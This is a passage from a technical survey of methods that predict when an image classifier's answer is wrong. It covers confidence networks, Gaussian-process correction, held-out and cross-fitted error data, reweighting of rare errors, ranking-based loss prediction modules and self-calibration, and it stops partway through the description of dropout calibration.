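Corbière and colleagues chose the true-class probability, $p_y$, as the target for their confidence network, ConfidNet. When the classifier is wrong, $p_y$ cannot exceed 0.5, because the predicted class has at least as much probability and the two add up to at most 1. The highest probability, $\hat p$, has no such limit. If $\hat p = 0.99$ for a wrong answer, $p_y$ is at most 0.01.

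For a classifier with $K$ classes, the answer is always right if $p_y > 1/2$, because no other class can have a higher probability. It is always wrong if $p_y < 1/K$, because the average probability across classes is $1/K$, so some other class must have a higher probability than the true one. Between $1/K$ and $1/2$, the answer can be right or wrong. This range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 with ten classes and from 0.001 to 0.5 with a thousand. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the $p_y$ values of right and wrong answers, which they attribute to the tendency of deep networks to give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

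These guarantees apply to the target, which can only be computed with the label. Correctness separates right from wrong answers perfectly but can still be hard to predict. The network has to estimate $p_y$ from the image alone, and its estimates for right and wrong answers can overlap even where the targets don't.

Training has three stages:

1. Train the classifier with cross-entropy, then freeze it.
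2. Attach five dense layers to its last hidden layer, ending in an output between 0 and 1. Train them to predict $p_y$ by minimising squared error.
3. Copy the classifier's feature-extracting layers and fine-tune the copy together with the new layers, at a lower learning rate and with dropout (the random switching-off of units) disabled. The original classifier stays the same, so its answers do too.

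The third stage raised AUPR-Error, the main measure Corbière and colleagues used, by one to two percentage points in the two cases they report. AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are the class to find. It is roughly the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged as the user flags more and more answers. A score with no information has an AUPR-Error equal to the classifier's error rate.

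| Data and classifier | AUPR-Error, softmax confidence | AUPR-Error, confidence network | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, confidence network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), one hidden layer | 37.7% | 57.4% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.1% | 45.9% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN), small convolutional network | 48.2% | 50.7% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
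| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Street scenes (CamVid), SegNet | 48.5% | 50.5% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

The confidence network did better in every comparison, but its large gains were on handwritten digits, where the classifiers make very few errors. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, it reduced the share of wrong answers accepted only from 47.5% to 44.9%. It showed no consistent advantage in later re-tests.

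#### Alternatives to the true-class probability

Corbière and colleagues also tried training the network to predict whether the classifier was correct, instead of the true-class probability. This lowered AUPR-Error from 49.9% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.5% to 49.0% on CamVid. They suggest that the true-class probability gives more detailed information about each example, which helps when there are few errors to learn from. They report similar results for a ranking loss, which trains the network to put examples in the right order.

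*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. Predicting correctness gave an AUROC of 97.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.1% for regressing the loss. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes, the figures were 88.6% and 84.8%. CLIP had not been trained on these tasks and averaged only 62.7% accuracy over 13 datasets, so it made many errors. This may explain why a more detailed target was unnecessary.

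The true-class ratio has a different weakness. It equals 1 for every right answer and less than 1 for every wrong one, but narrow mistakes come very close to 1. If the wrong class has 51% and the true class 49%, the ratio is 0.96. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, add a penalty that applies only to wrong answers:

$$t = \frac{p_y}{\hat p + (1-c)(p_y + \alpha)}$$

A right answer still gets a target of exactly 1. For a wrong answer, $\hat p > p_y$ and $p_y < 1/2$, so the target is below $1/(2(1+\alpha))$. With $\alpha = 0$ this bound is 0.5, whatever the number of classes. The misclassified ape in the table would get 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. As $\alpha$ grows, the targets for errors shrink towards zero and the method approaches predicting correctness.

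### Modelling the gap with a Gaussian process

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, chose the gap as the target for their detector, RED. A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new input from the values at similar training inputs. It also returns a variance, which is larger when no training input is very similar. RED measures similarity with a kernel that has one term for the inputs and one for the classifier's probabilities:

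$$k\big((x,p),(x',p')\big) = k_{\text{in}}(x,x') + k_{\text{out}}(p,p')$$

To train it, Qiu and Miikkulainen run the classifier on its training and validation data and compute the gap $r_i = c_i - \hat p_i$ for each example. They then fit the kernel's settings to these gaps. For a new input, the predicted gap is

$$\bar r_* = k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} r$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between training examples, $k_*$ those between the new input and the training examples, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The detection score is $\hat p_* + \bar r_*$. If the classifier gave similar photographs 60% confidence but was right on only 30% of them, the predicted gap is about −0.3 and the score about 0.3.

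When an input is unlike anything in the training data, RED predicts a gap close to zero, so the score stays close to the softmax confidence. RED is therefore unlikely to make the score much worse, but it also leaves confident errors uncorrected. The variance separately indicates that the correction is unreliable.

Qiu and Miikkulainen compared eight methods on 125 small public datasets, with ten runs on each. RED had a mean rank of 1.39 by average precision in finding errors, compared with 2.93 for softmax confidence and 6.13 for the confidence network. RED was significantly better than softmax confidence on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. Its relative gains were largest when the classifier was very accurate or the training data contained few errors. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 classifier, average precision was 49.9% for RED, 47.1% for softmax confidence and 45.8% for the confidence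 network. All the methods received the logits as input in that test, which may have hurt the confidence network because its usual input is a larger hidden layer.

RED cannot work if the classifier makes no errors on its training and validation data. Every gap is then zero or positive, so the model could only learn to raise the classifier's confidence.

### Inputs

An error predictor's input must include information about the answer it evaluates. The last hidden layer provides this indirectly, because the classifier computes its logits from that layer, and RED receives the probabilities directly. Lafon and colleagues measured the effect of omitting this information with CLIP, whose image features describe the picture but not the candidate descriptions. To supply it, they added the description CLIP chose and a summary of all the candidates, weighted by their relevance to the image. The table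 shows the AUROC for detecting errors. In CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, the candidates are the captions of the images in the same batch.

| Inputs to the error predictor | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax confidence) | 89.9% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Image features | 96.4% | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| Image features and chosen description | 97.9% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Image features and summary of candidates | 97.7% | 86.1% | 93.6% |
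| All three | 98.3% | 89.5% | 95.2% |

Image features are almost enough to predict the classifier's errors when there are ten fixed and very different classes. With a thousand classes, a predictor that uses only the image does worse than the classifier's own confidence. On CC12M, the same image can be easy or hard depending on the other captions, which an image-only predictor cannot take into account.

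### Too few errors in the training data

The VGG-16 that Corbière and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 correctly classified 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out images. At these rates, it misclassifies about 2,000 of 45,000 training images and would misclassify about 15,300 of 45,000 new ones.

As a result, the error predictor has few failures to learn from, and the losses it learns are too low. A predictor that matched the training data perfectly would estimate an average error rate of 4% when the real rate on new images is 34%. The failures may also be unusual, such as mislabelled images that the classifier could not fit.

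Estimates that are too low can still rank inputs well, which may be why Corbière and colleagues got good results from training errors. Estimates on the right scale require errors from data the classifier did not train on.

### Held-out errors and irreducible noise

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, give the simplest procedure for this, which is their Algorithm 1:

1. Set aside labelled examples before training the classifier.
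2. Run the trained classifier on them and record its loss on each.
3. Train an error predictor $e(x)$ on these losses by minimising squared error.
4. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the irreducible noise, which gives $u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$.

Irreducible noise is the loss that even the best possible classifier would have, because the input does not determine the label. Suppose 60% of images of a certain kind show a tumour, and the classifier gives each one a 90% probability of showing a tumour. Its expected cross-entropy loss is 0.98. A classifier that gave the correct 60% would still have a loss of 0.67, so the remaining 0.31 comes from the first classifier's faults. Lahlou and colleagues call this remainder epistemic uncertainty, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

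They describe three ways to obtain $a(x)$. If the labels contain no noise, $a(x)$ is zero. If someone can measure the same input several times, as in replicated laboratory experiments, the variance of the results gives an estimate of $a(x)$ for squared loss. If neither applies, they set $a(x)$ to zero and treat $e(x)$ as a cautious overestimate. They did this for image classification, where measuring the noise would have required a study of how often people disagree about the labels.

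Subtracting the noise makes sense when choosing which images to label next, because new labels cannot remove irreducible noise. The full loss is the better guide for deciding which answers to refuse as unreliable. A hospital would want a pathologist to check the images in the example whether the classifier's errors came from poor training or ambiguous tissue.

Training on held-out data can help or hurt the detector. When Corbière and colleagues trained the confidence network on a held-out 10% of the data instead of the training set, AUPR-Error rose slightly on CIFAR-100, from 73.7% to 73.9%. It fell from 49.9% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10, and for the simpler of the two digit classifiers it fell from 57.3% to 33.4%, which is worse than softmax confidence. The likely reason is that the held-out sets contain different numbers of errors. The held-out tenth of CIFAR-100 contains about 1,700 errors, almost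 as many as the rest of the training set, while a digit classifier with 99% accuracy makes only about 60 errors on 6,000 held-out digits. A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave less data for training the classifier.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting produces out-of-sample errors for the whole training set, at the cost of training several classifiers:

1. Divide the labelled data into, say, five parts, or folds.
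2. Train a classifier on four of them and record its losses on the fifth.
3. Repeat until every fold has been the one left out.
4. Train the error predictor on all the recorded losses.
5. Train the final classifier on all the data.

On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, this would yield about 17,000 errors if each of the five classifiers were as accurate as the VGG-16. The method works because each classifier's errors are measured on examples it did not train on. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the recorded errors therefore have roughly the same distribution as the final model's errors on new data. *Cross-Fitted Residual Utility for Primary-Preserving Cognitive Decision Correction in Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) uses the same method for a classifier of radio signals. A second model decides when to change the classifier's answer,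 and training it on predictions for examples the classifier had trained on would make the candidate answers seem more reliable than they are.

With few folds, each classifier trains on much less data than the final one and makes more errors. Using more folds brings the classifiers closer to the final one but takes longer, because there are more of them to train. *GeoQ* (2026), which predicts the errors of networks that approximate scientific simulations, notes that using many folds also makes each held-out set smaller, so it covers less of the variation between inputs.

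Cross-fitting also causes a problem for predictors that use hidden layers, because the recorded errors come from the five temporary classifiers. Separately trained networks do not store the same information in the same units, so a predictor trained on the temporary classifiers' hidden layers would not work on the final classifier's. Training it on the final classifier's hidden layers instead does not solve the problem, because that classifier has trained on every example. The output probabilities, the image itself and features from a separate pretrained network are safer inputs.

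Lahlou and colleagues use a variant in which they repeatedly split the data at random, train on all parts but one and record the losses on the remaining part. For an image experiment they split CIFAR-10 by class instead, so the left-out images came from classes that the temporary classifier had never trained on. They also gave the error predictor an estimate of how common similar inputs were in the training data, and a measure of the model's variance. On images of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and true loss was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble of networks. The correlation is modest, but the experiment shows that choosing which examples to hold out can prepare a predictor for a particular kind of failure.

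### Giving rare errors more weight

Even out-of-sample data usually contain many more right answers than wrong ones, so a predictor can reach a low training loss by calling everything right. One remedy is to multiply the training loss on errors by a weight. Lafon and colleagues use

$$w = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}}\right)$$

computed separately for each training batch. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, each error counts 2.3 times. This raised the AUROC from 97.7% to 98.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.6% to 89.5% on ImageNet.

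Weighting also changes the scale of the estimates. If the real chance of error is $q$, a predictor trained with weighted cross-entropy learns $wq/(wq+1-q)$. With a weight of 2.3, it estimates a 10% chance of error as about 20%. The ranking stays the same, but the user has to correct the scale before reading the output as a probability.

Another remedy is to fix the share of errors in each batch. Singh and colleagues did this for a classifier of ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, which made about one error for every eight right answers. They put a set number of errors in each batch of 64, going through the errors repeatedly in a new random order each time, and gave more weight to classes with few errors. With 20 errors per batch, AUPR-Error was 96.0%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary regression on the same target. It was 91.1% with 10 errors per batch and 52.8% with about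 49. Adding copies of the errors to the training data instead gave only 29.9%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but their method also repeats errors, so overfitting alone cannot explain the result.

In these experiments, the training method mattered more than the target. With the true-class probability as the target, rebalancing the batches raised AUPR-Error from 25.4% to 83.1%, and switching to the new target added another 13 points. Singh and colleagues also conclude that a continuous target is better than correctness, which scored only 25.9%, but most of that poor result seems to come from how they trained the predictor. When they set $\alpha$ to 5, every error had a target below 0.09 and every right answer a target of 1, which is almost the same as correctness, and this version scored 90.4% with rebalanced batches.

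### The steep-slope loss

On large datasets, an error predictor can end up calling almost every answer right. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, studied a vision transformer that was right on 83.9% of ImageNet's validation images. They fine-tuned a second transformer on the 1.2 million training images to predict whether the first one's answer was right. Trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the second transformer accepted 99.99% of the right answers but flagged only 0.02% of the wrong ones. A different threshold would not have helped much, because the AUROC was 51.6%, barely better than chance.

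Their remedy is a loss that penalises missed errors more steeply. Let $z$ be the predictor's output before conversion to a probability, positive for "right" and negative for "wrong", and let $s(z) = z/(1+|z|)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. The steep-slope loss is

$$\ell_{SS} = \begin{cases} e^{-\alpha^+ s(z)} - e^{-\alpha^+} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ e^{\alpha^- s(z)} - e^{-\alpha^-} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

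The paper prints $s(z)$ with the opposite signs, which would push $z$ in the wrong direction. The signs above are the ones that match its description. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha^+$ to 1 and $\alpha^-$ to 3 for the transformer, so the largest possible penalty is 2.4 for scoring a right answer as wrong and 20.0 for scoring a wrong answer as right. Because both penalties have a limit, no single example can dominate training.

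The steep-slope loss raised the share of flagged errors to 38.3% and the AUROC to 73.7%, but the share of correct answers accepted fell to 87.5%. Ordinary weighting can provide part of this gain. In a single run, a class-weighted version of the focal loss, which concentrates on hard examples, reached an AUROC of 69.5%. For a weaker classifier with almost twice as many errors, the two losses had nearly the same AUROC, 73.8% for the weighted focal loss and 74.2% for the steep-slope loss.

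Luo and colleagues also report that AUPR-Error on ImageNet fell from 15.8% to 10.3%, and attribute this to how the measure behaves when a predictor labels every classification as correct. A calculation error is more likely. A score with no information would have an AUPR-Error of 16.1%, the classifier's error rate, and a score with an AUROC of 73.7% cannot have one below about 24%. One would expect a figure of 10.3% if the ranking had been reversed.

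A more serious gap is that the ImageNet comparison omits softmax confidence, so it does not show that the trained predictor was better than the classifier's own estimate. The CIFAR-10 comparison includes it, with an AUROC of 92.2% for the steep-slope loss and 91.5% for softmax confidence. The predictor also learned from errors the classifier made on its training data, and changing the loss function cannot make those errors representative of new data.

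### How much labelled data this takes

Chan (2026), in *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, measured how a failure detector's performance depends on the amount of labelled data. The detector checks a system that estimates an object's orientation from the positions of a few keypoints in an image. An estimate counts as a failure if it is off by more than a chosen angle. The detector is a logistic regression that uses the distances between keypoints, the keypoints' consistency with the estimated orientation and the system's confidence in each keypoint.

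The dataset has 1,214 images of eight objects. Chan normally trained on 20% of them, about 243, and tested on the rest. The average AUROC for predicting errors above 5° was 83.0%, compared with 66.3% for the system's own confidence. Chan then cut the training share from 50% to 10%. Performance stayed almost the same at the 5° threshold, but at 10°, where failures are rarer, the area under the precision-recall curve and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, each fell by about five points.

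The number of failures explains the difference better than the number of images. For one of the objects, a drill, 210 estimates were off by more than 5° but only 43 by more than 10°. A tenth of the data would contain about 21 failures at the 5° threshold and four at 10°. The number of labelled examples a user needs is roughly the number of failures required divided by the error rate. Collecting 200 failures takes about 600 labelled images if the classifier is wrong on a third of them, but 20,000 if it is wrong on 1%.

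Larger predictors need more failures to train on than a logistic regression does. Lafon and colleagues' detector needed 2.5% of ImageNet's training data, or about 30,000 images, to beat softmax confidence. A new source of data can also require new labels. When Singh and colleagues applied their raga detector to recordings from another archive, its AUROC was 62.6%, compared with 80.6% for softmax confidence. Fine-tuning the detector on 5% of the new archive's labelled training samples raised its AUROC to 98.2%.

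## Training the predictor to rank losses

A detector that only ranks inputs does not need to predict losses on their true scale. Yoo and Kweon relied on this to train a loss predictor alongside the network whose loss it predicts, by comparing training examples in pairs. They built it for active learning, in which a network repeatedly picks the unlabelled examples that people should label next.

### The loss prediction module

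The loss prediction module is a small head that uses features from several layers of the main network. With ResNet-18, it works as follows:

1. Take the output of each of the network's four blocks of layers. Each output is a stack of feature maps, which are grids of values showing where in the image a pattern occurs.
2. Average each map over all its positions (global average pooling), leaving one number per map.
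3. Pass the numbers from each block through a fully connected layer that produces 128 values.
4. Join the four sets into 512 values and convert them to a single number, the predicted loss, with a last fully connected layer.

The module adds about 120,000 weights to a network of about 11 million. Yoo and Kweon also tried deeper and wider modules, which made little difference. Because the module takes input from early layers as well as late ones, it can use information that the classifier has discarded by its last layer.

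The network and the module train together on a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{target}}(\hat y, y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{loss}}(g, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's true loss on a labelled training example, $g$ is the module's prediction of it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the module's objective. Training already computes the true loss, so obtaining it requires no extra computation.

### Why squared error fails when the true loss is falling

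The obvious choice for $L_{\text{loss}}$ is the squared error, $(g-\ell)^2$. Yoo and Kweon tried it and found that active learning with the resulting module did worse than earlier methods. They blame the scale of the true loss, which falls as the network learns. For a batch of $B$ examples with mean prediction $\bar g$ and mean true loss $\bar\ell$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i (g_i-\ell_i)^2 = (\bar g-\bar\ell)^2 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \big[(g_i-\bar g)-(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\big]^2$$

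Only the last term depends on how the examples compare with each other. The term before it measures whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, and it grows whenever the network improves faster than the module's predictions adjust.

Suppose the true losses of two images fall from 2.4 and 2.0 to 0.5 and 0.1. If the module still predicts 2.4 and 2.0, it ranks the images correctly but has a mean squared error of 3.61. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.5 would reverse the ranking but reduce the error to 0.16. Squared error therefore rewards the module mainly for matching the average loss.

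The evidence against squared error is weaker than this argument suggests. Yoo and Kweon set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for squared error and to 1 for their own objective, so their comparison changed both the objective and $\lambda$. Joint training with squared error has also worked elsewhere. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was the best of eleven approaches in an earlier benchmark of uncertainty estimates, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) uses the same objective. One possible reason for its success is that the loss falls less during training when the network is already pretrained, as it was when Kirchhof and colleagues ran the method themselves.

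### The pairwise hinge loss

Yoo and Kweon's solution was to divide each batch into pairs and penalise the module only for the difference between its two predictions:

$$L_{\text{loss}} = \max\big(0,\; -s\,(g_i - g_j) + \xi\big), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \ell_i > \ell_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The indicator $s$ records which example has the higher true loss. The penalty is zero only if the module predicts a higher loss for that example by at least the margin $\xi$, which Yoo and Kweon set to 1. Adding the same amount to every prediction does not change the penalty, so the module no longer has to track a general fall in the loss.

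The table shows the penalty for several predictions when the true losses are 2.0 and 0.1.

| Predicted losses | Difference | Ranking penalty | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| 9.0 and 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 36.5 |
| 2.0 and 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

Predictions of 0.9 and 0.4 are in the right order but too close together, so the penalty is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Predictions of 9.0 and 5.0 have no penalty, although they are meaningless as losses. A cross-entropy loss of 5.0 would mean that the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.7%, when it gave about 90%.

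The margin can penalise correct predictions. If the true losses were 0.2 and 0.1, a module that predicted them exactly would incur a penalty of 0.9. Ranking therefore pushes predictions of small losses apart. Anyone who needs the predictions as losses or probabilities has to restore the scale, for example by self-calibration.

### Results in active learning

Yoo and Kweon started with 1,000 randomly chosen labelled examples. In each cycle they trained the network, then labelled the 1,000 examples with the highest predicted losses and added them to the training set. On CIFAR-10 they chose from 10,000 random images each time, because the most uncertain images in a large pool tend to resemble each other.

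They compared the module with random selection, selection by the entropy of the network's output, and core-set selection, which picks examples that together represent the whole pool. The table gives the main network's performance after the last cycle.

| Task and measure | Random | Core-set | Entropy | Loss prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 87.64% | 90.10% | 90.59% | 91.01% |
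| Object detection, mean average precision | 71.17% | 71.71% | 72.22% | 73.38% |
| Human pose, body points located correctly | 78.62% | 79.85% | 78.99% | 80.46% |

The module did best on all three tasks, but on CIFAR-10 it beat entropy by only 0.42 points. Simple scores based on the classifier's own probabilities have remained strong in image classification. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) found that methods such as margin sampling, which picks images whose two highest probabilities are close, did significantly better than random selection. Methods that look for diverse examples, including core-set, did not consistently do significantly better than random selection.

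The module is more useful where the network produces no class probabilities. In pose estimation, its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the true loss, compared with 0.45 for entropy. However, entropy is a weaker baseline here than in classification, because the pose network outputs a heatmap for each body part and Yoo and Kweon had to apply a softmax to each heatmap to compute entropy.

Yoo and Kweon also measured ranking accuracy, the share of test-example pairs whose losses the module ranks in the right order. It reached 90.7% on CIFAR-10, about 75% for pose estimation and about 70% for object detection. The squared-error version did worse on CIFAR-10.

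A module can reach a ranking accuracy of 90.7% and still detect errors poorly. The classifier was right on 91% of the test images, so only about 16% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. A module could order more than half of those pairs incorrectly and still reach 90.7% if it ordered all the others correctly. The AUROC counts only pairs of a failure and a success, so it would be more informative for a failure detector.

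Mistakes also matter less when choosing data to label than when refusing predictions, because a badly chosen image wastes one label, while a missed failure means someone acts on a wrong answer. In active learning, the module only compares images within one pool and is retrained in the next cycle, so the scale of its predicted losses doesn't matter. A refusal threshold has to work on images that arrive later, and because the scale is arbitrary, the user has to choose a new threshold every time the module is retrained. Researchers nevertheless later used the same objective to flag unreliable classifications of skin lesions.

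### Weaknesses of pairwise ranking and newer objectives

The pairwise loss compares single observed losses rather than expected losses, so it can rank images prone to rare, confident errors too low. Suppose that in half of a dataset, the classifier is confidently wrong on a tenth of the images, with a loss of 5, and has a loss of 0.05 on the rest. In the other half, it is always right, with a loss of 0.3. The safe image then has the higher loss in 90% of pairs that take one image from each half. If the module can tell the halves apart but cannot tell which images in the error-prone half are misclassified, the ranking penalty is lowest when it scores the safe images a full margin above the error-prone ones. A user who rejected the images with the highest scores would discard only correct answers. Squared error would give the right order, with predictions of 0.545 for the error-prone images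 and 0.3 for the safe ones.

The indicator also treats a difference of 0.001 between two true losses the same as a difference of 5. Kirchhof and colleagues tried ignoring pairs with nearly equal losses, but this had no measurable effect.

The hinge loss has a related weakness, since it corrects every pair that falls short of the margin equally strongly. In the example with true losses of 2.0 and 0.1, predictions of 0.4 and 0.9 are in the wrong order, but the hinge loss corrects them no more strongly than predictions of 0.9 and 0.4, which are in the right order. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) compares five losses for pairwise ranking and favours the squared hinge, whose correction grows with the shortfall from the margin and is zero once a pair satisfies it. In this example, the squared hinge would correct the reversed pair three times as strongly as the correctly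 ordered one.

Yoo and Kweon's method uses only 64 of the 8,128 possible pairs in a batch of 128 images. A listwise objective instead compares the predicted and true order of the whole batch. If three images have true losses of 2.0, 0.7 and 0.1, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 have ranks 1, 3 and 2, so the mean squared difference in rank is 0.67. Ranks change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training, so these methods replace them with a smooth approximation. *RaCo* (2026) uses such a loss to give matching points in two photographs of a scene similar ranks. Listwise training has also produced good results with loss prediction modules in active learning. Listwise training uses more of each batch than pairwise training, but it also discards the scale of the losses.

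A ranking loss can also supplement an absolute target. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an estimator of how hard a prompt is for a language model. Regression alone tends to pull the estimates for the easiest and hardest prompts towards the average, so the method adds a pairwise margin loss to a cross-entropy loss on the language model's average score. The cross-entropy loss keeps the estimates on the same scale as the scores, and the margin loss separates the estimates for easy and hard prompts, although too large a margin would distort the scale of the estimates.

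Comparisons help only on some problems. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a study of learned reward functions, cites experiments on Atari games in which neither comparisons nor regression on numerical scores consistently led to better play.

### What joint training does to the classifier

In joint training, the module's objective also changes the layers it shares with the classifier, by an amount that depends on the objective's weight, $\lambda$. For pose estimation, Yoo and Kweon set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 because the pose loss was only about 0.001 after a few passes through the data. Two equal predictions have a ranking penalty of 1, so with $\lambda = 1$ the module's objective would have been about a thousand times larger than the pose loss.

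The balance between the two losses also shifts during training. Training adjusts the weights according to each loss's gradient, and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the classifier fits its examples. When the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the gradient on that class's logit is only −0.01. The hinge loss gradient stays at full size for every pair inside the margin, so the hinge loss can have relatively more influence on the shared layers as training continues.

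This is a likely reason why Yoo and Kweon stopped the module's gradient from reaching the main network after 60% of training, although they do not explain the choice. The cutoff came after epoch 120 of 200 on CIFAR-10 and after epoch 75 of 125 for pose estimation. From then on, the main network trained only on its own task, while the module continued to learn from the network's features.

Squared error carries an additional risk. The combined loss on one example is $\ell + \lambda(g-\ell)^2$, and its derivative with respect to the true loss is

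$$1 - 2\lambda(g-\ell)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is negative whenever the prediction is more than 0.5 too high. Training would then raise the classifier's loss on that example to bring it closer to the prediction. Detaching the target, which means treating $\ell$ as a constant in the squared term, prevents this. The pairwise loss avoids the problem because it uses the true losses only to set the indicator.

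Even when the target is detached, the gradient still reaches the shared layers through the prediction. Kirchhof and colleagues found that the two objectives interfered in a vision transformer and degraded the shared features. The existing implementation dealt with this by ending training at around epoch 12. Kirchhof and colleagues instead placed a stop-gradient between the module and the shared layers, so the module could use the features but not change them. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), a longer account of the work, adds that they tried methods for reconciling conflicting gradients, but the stop-gradient was simpler and worked best.

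Kirchhof and colleagues tested the features by checking how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, using pictures of birds, cars and products. With their changes, this share rose by 6.5 percentage points. The module's AUROC for detecting wrong neighbours rose by 2.1 points, with a variation of 3.0 between runs, so blocking its gradient did not noticeably hurt it. They had also switched to a ranking loss, trained the module for longer and left the pretrained network frozen, so blocking the gradient may not account for the whole improvement. The printed formula for their ranking loss lacks a minus sign and would train the module to rank losses in reverse order, but Yoo and Kweon's formula is correct.

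Joint training can also harm the predictor. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) studies a classifier with a jointly trained head that selects which inputs to accept. The head sometimes accepted inputs the classifier was uncertain about and rejected others it was confident about. The paper proposes an extra loss that aligns the head with the classifier's uncertainty. This removes arbitrary disagreements, but it could make the head less likely to reject inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

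### When to freeze the classifier

Freezing the classifier keeps its answers the same, which matters if a hospital has already validated it or cannot retrain it. The user can then train the error predictor using the classifier's errors on held-out examples. Yoo and Kweon's module instead learns from the training examples, where the classifier's losses are lower than on new data.

Training also takes much less computation, because the features never change and the user can compute them once and store them. Kirchhof and colleagues trained a module for a large vision transformer in under two and a half hours on one graphics processor, compared with 18 days for the standard joint method. For a smaller transformer, the module's AUROC on the data it was trained on was 79.1%, slightly below the 79.8% for the entropy of the original classifier. It beat entropy on seven of twelve other datasets. The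 module's advantage was partly its smaller size, since the classifier's output layer for 21,000 classes has 17 million weights.

Several recent systems follow the same approach. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) adds an error head to a frozen regression network to avoid the instability of training both together. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does the same for a robot's control network, with a head that estimates the error in the robot's planned actions. Because the head learns from the same demonstrations as the control network, its training data also include deliberately misleading examples that show it situations where the network goes wrong.

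A compromise is to train the main network first and add the error head later. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026), a paper on separating surface colour from lighting in images, trains the main heads alone for 55 epochs, then everything together for 25. Without the first stage, the network could lower its training loss by predicting high uncertainty everywhere instead of improving its answers.

The main drawback of freezing the classifier is that its features may lack information about its errors. Yoo and Kweon's module recovers some of this information by using several layers. Corbière and colleagues recover more by fine-tuning a copy of the feature layers, which leaves the classifier unchanged, but the copy has to run on every input.

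Freezing also removes Yoo and Kweon's objection to squared error, since the true losses no longer change during training. Kirchhof and colleagues still preferred ranking because later users might apply their module to a task with a different loss. They acknowledge that ranking leaves the scores uncalibrated. Regression on held-out data is the more natural choice when the classifier is fixed, the loss is known, and the user needs the size of the losses as well as their order.

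## Keeping predicted losses consistent with the classifier: self-calibration

An error predictor trained by ranking can order inputs correctly, but its outputs are not losses. Self-calibration tries to put them on the primary classifier's loss scale by tying each prediction during training to losses computed from that classifier, with some tolerance where the classifier's loss is uncertain. A user could then read an output of 0.8 as an expected cross-entropy loss of about 0.8.

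Papers use several names for methods of this kind. *Dropout calibration* keeps the predicted loss within the range of losses that the classifier produces when some of its units are randomly switched off. *Interval calibration*, an older and stricter idea, requires that an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time actually does so. *Uncertainty matching* trains one network so that its uncertainty agrees with another's.

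### Dropout calibration

*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) introduced dropout calibration as part of PRoFILE, a method for explaining a classifier's answers. PRoFILE hides one part of the input at a time and records how much the predicted loss rises. A larger rise means that part mattered more to the answer. The loss predictor is a small head trained jointly with the classifier, like Yoo and Kweon's.

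The method relies on Monte Carlo dropout. Networks often train with dropout, and leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different prediction on each pass. Researchers commonly use this variation as a measure of the network's uncertainty. For each labelled training example, dropout calibration works as follows:

1. Run the classifier $T$ times with dropout on, and use the label to compute the true loss each time.
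2. Take the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of these losses.
3. Average the hidden-layer values over the $T$ passes and give them to the loss predictor, which returns an estimate $g$.
4. Penalise $g$ if it falls outside the interval from $m-s$ to $m+s$, or too close to either end.

The penalty is a two-sided hinge:

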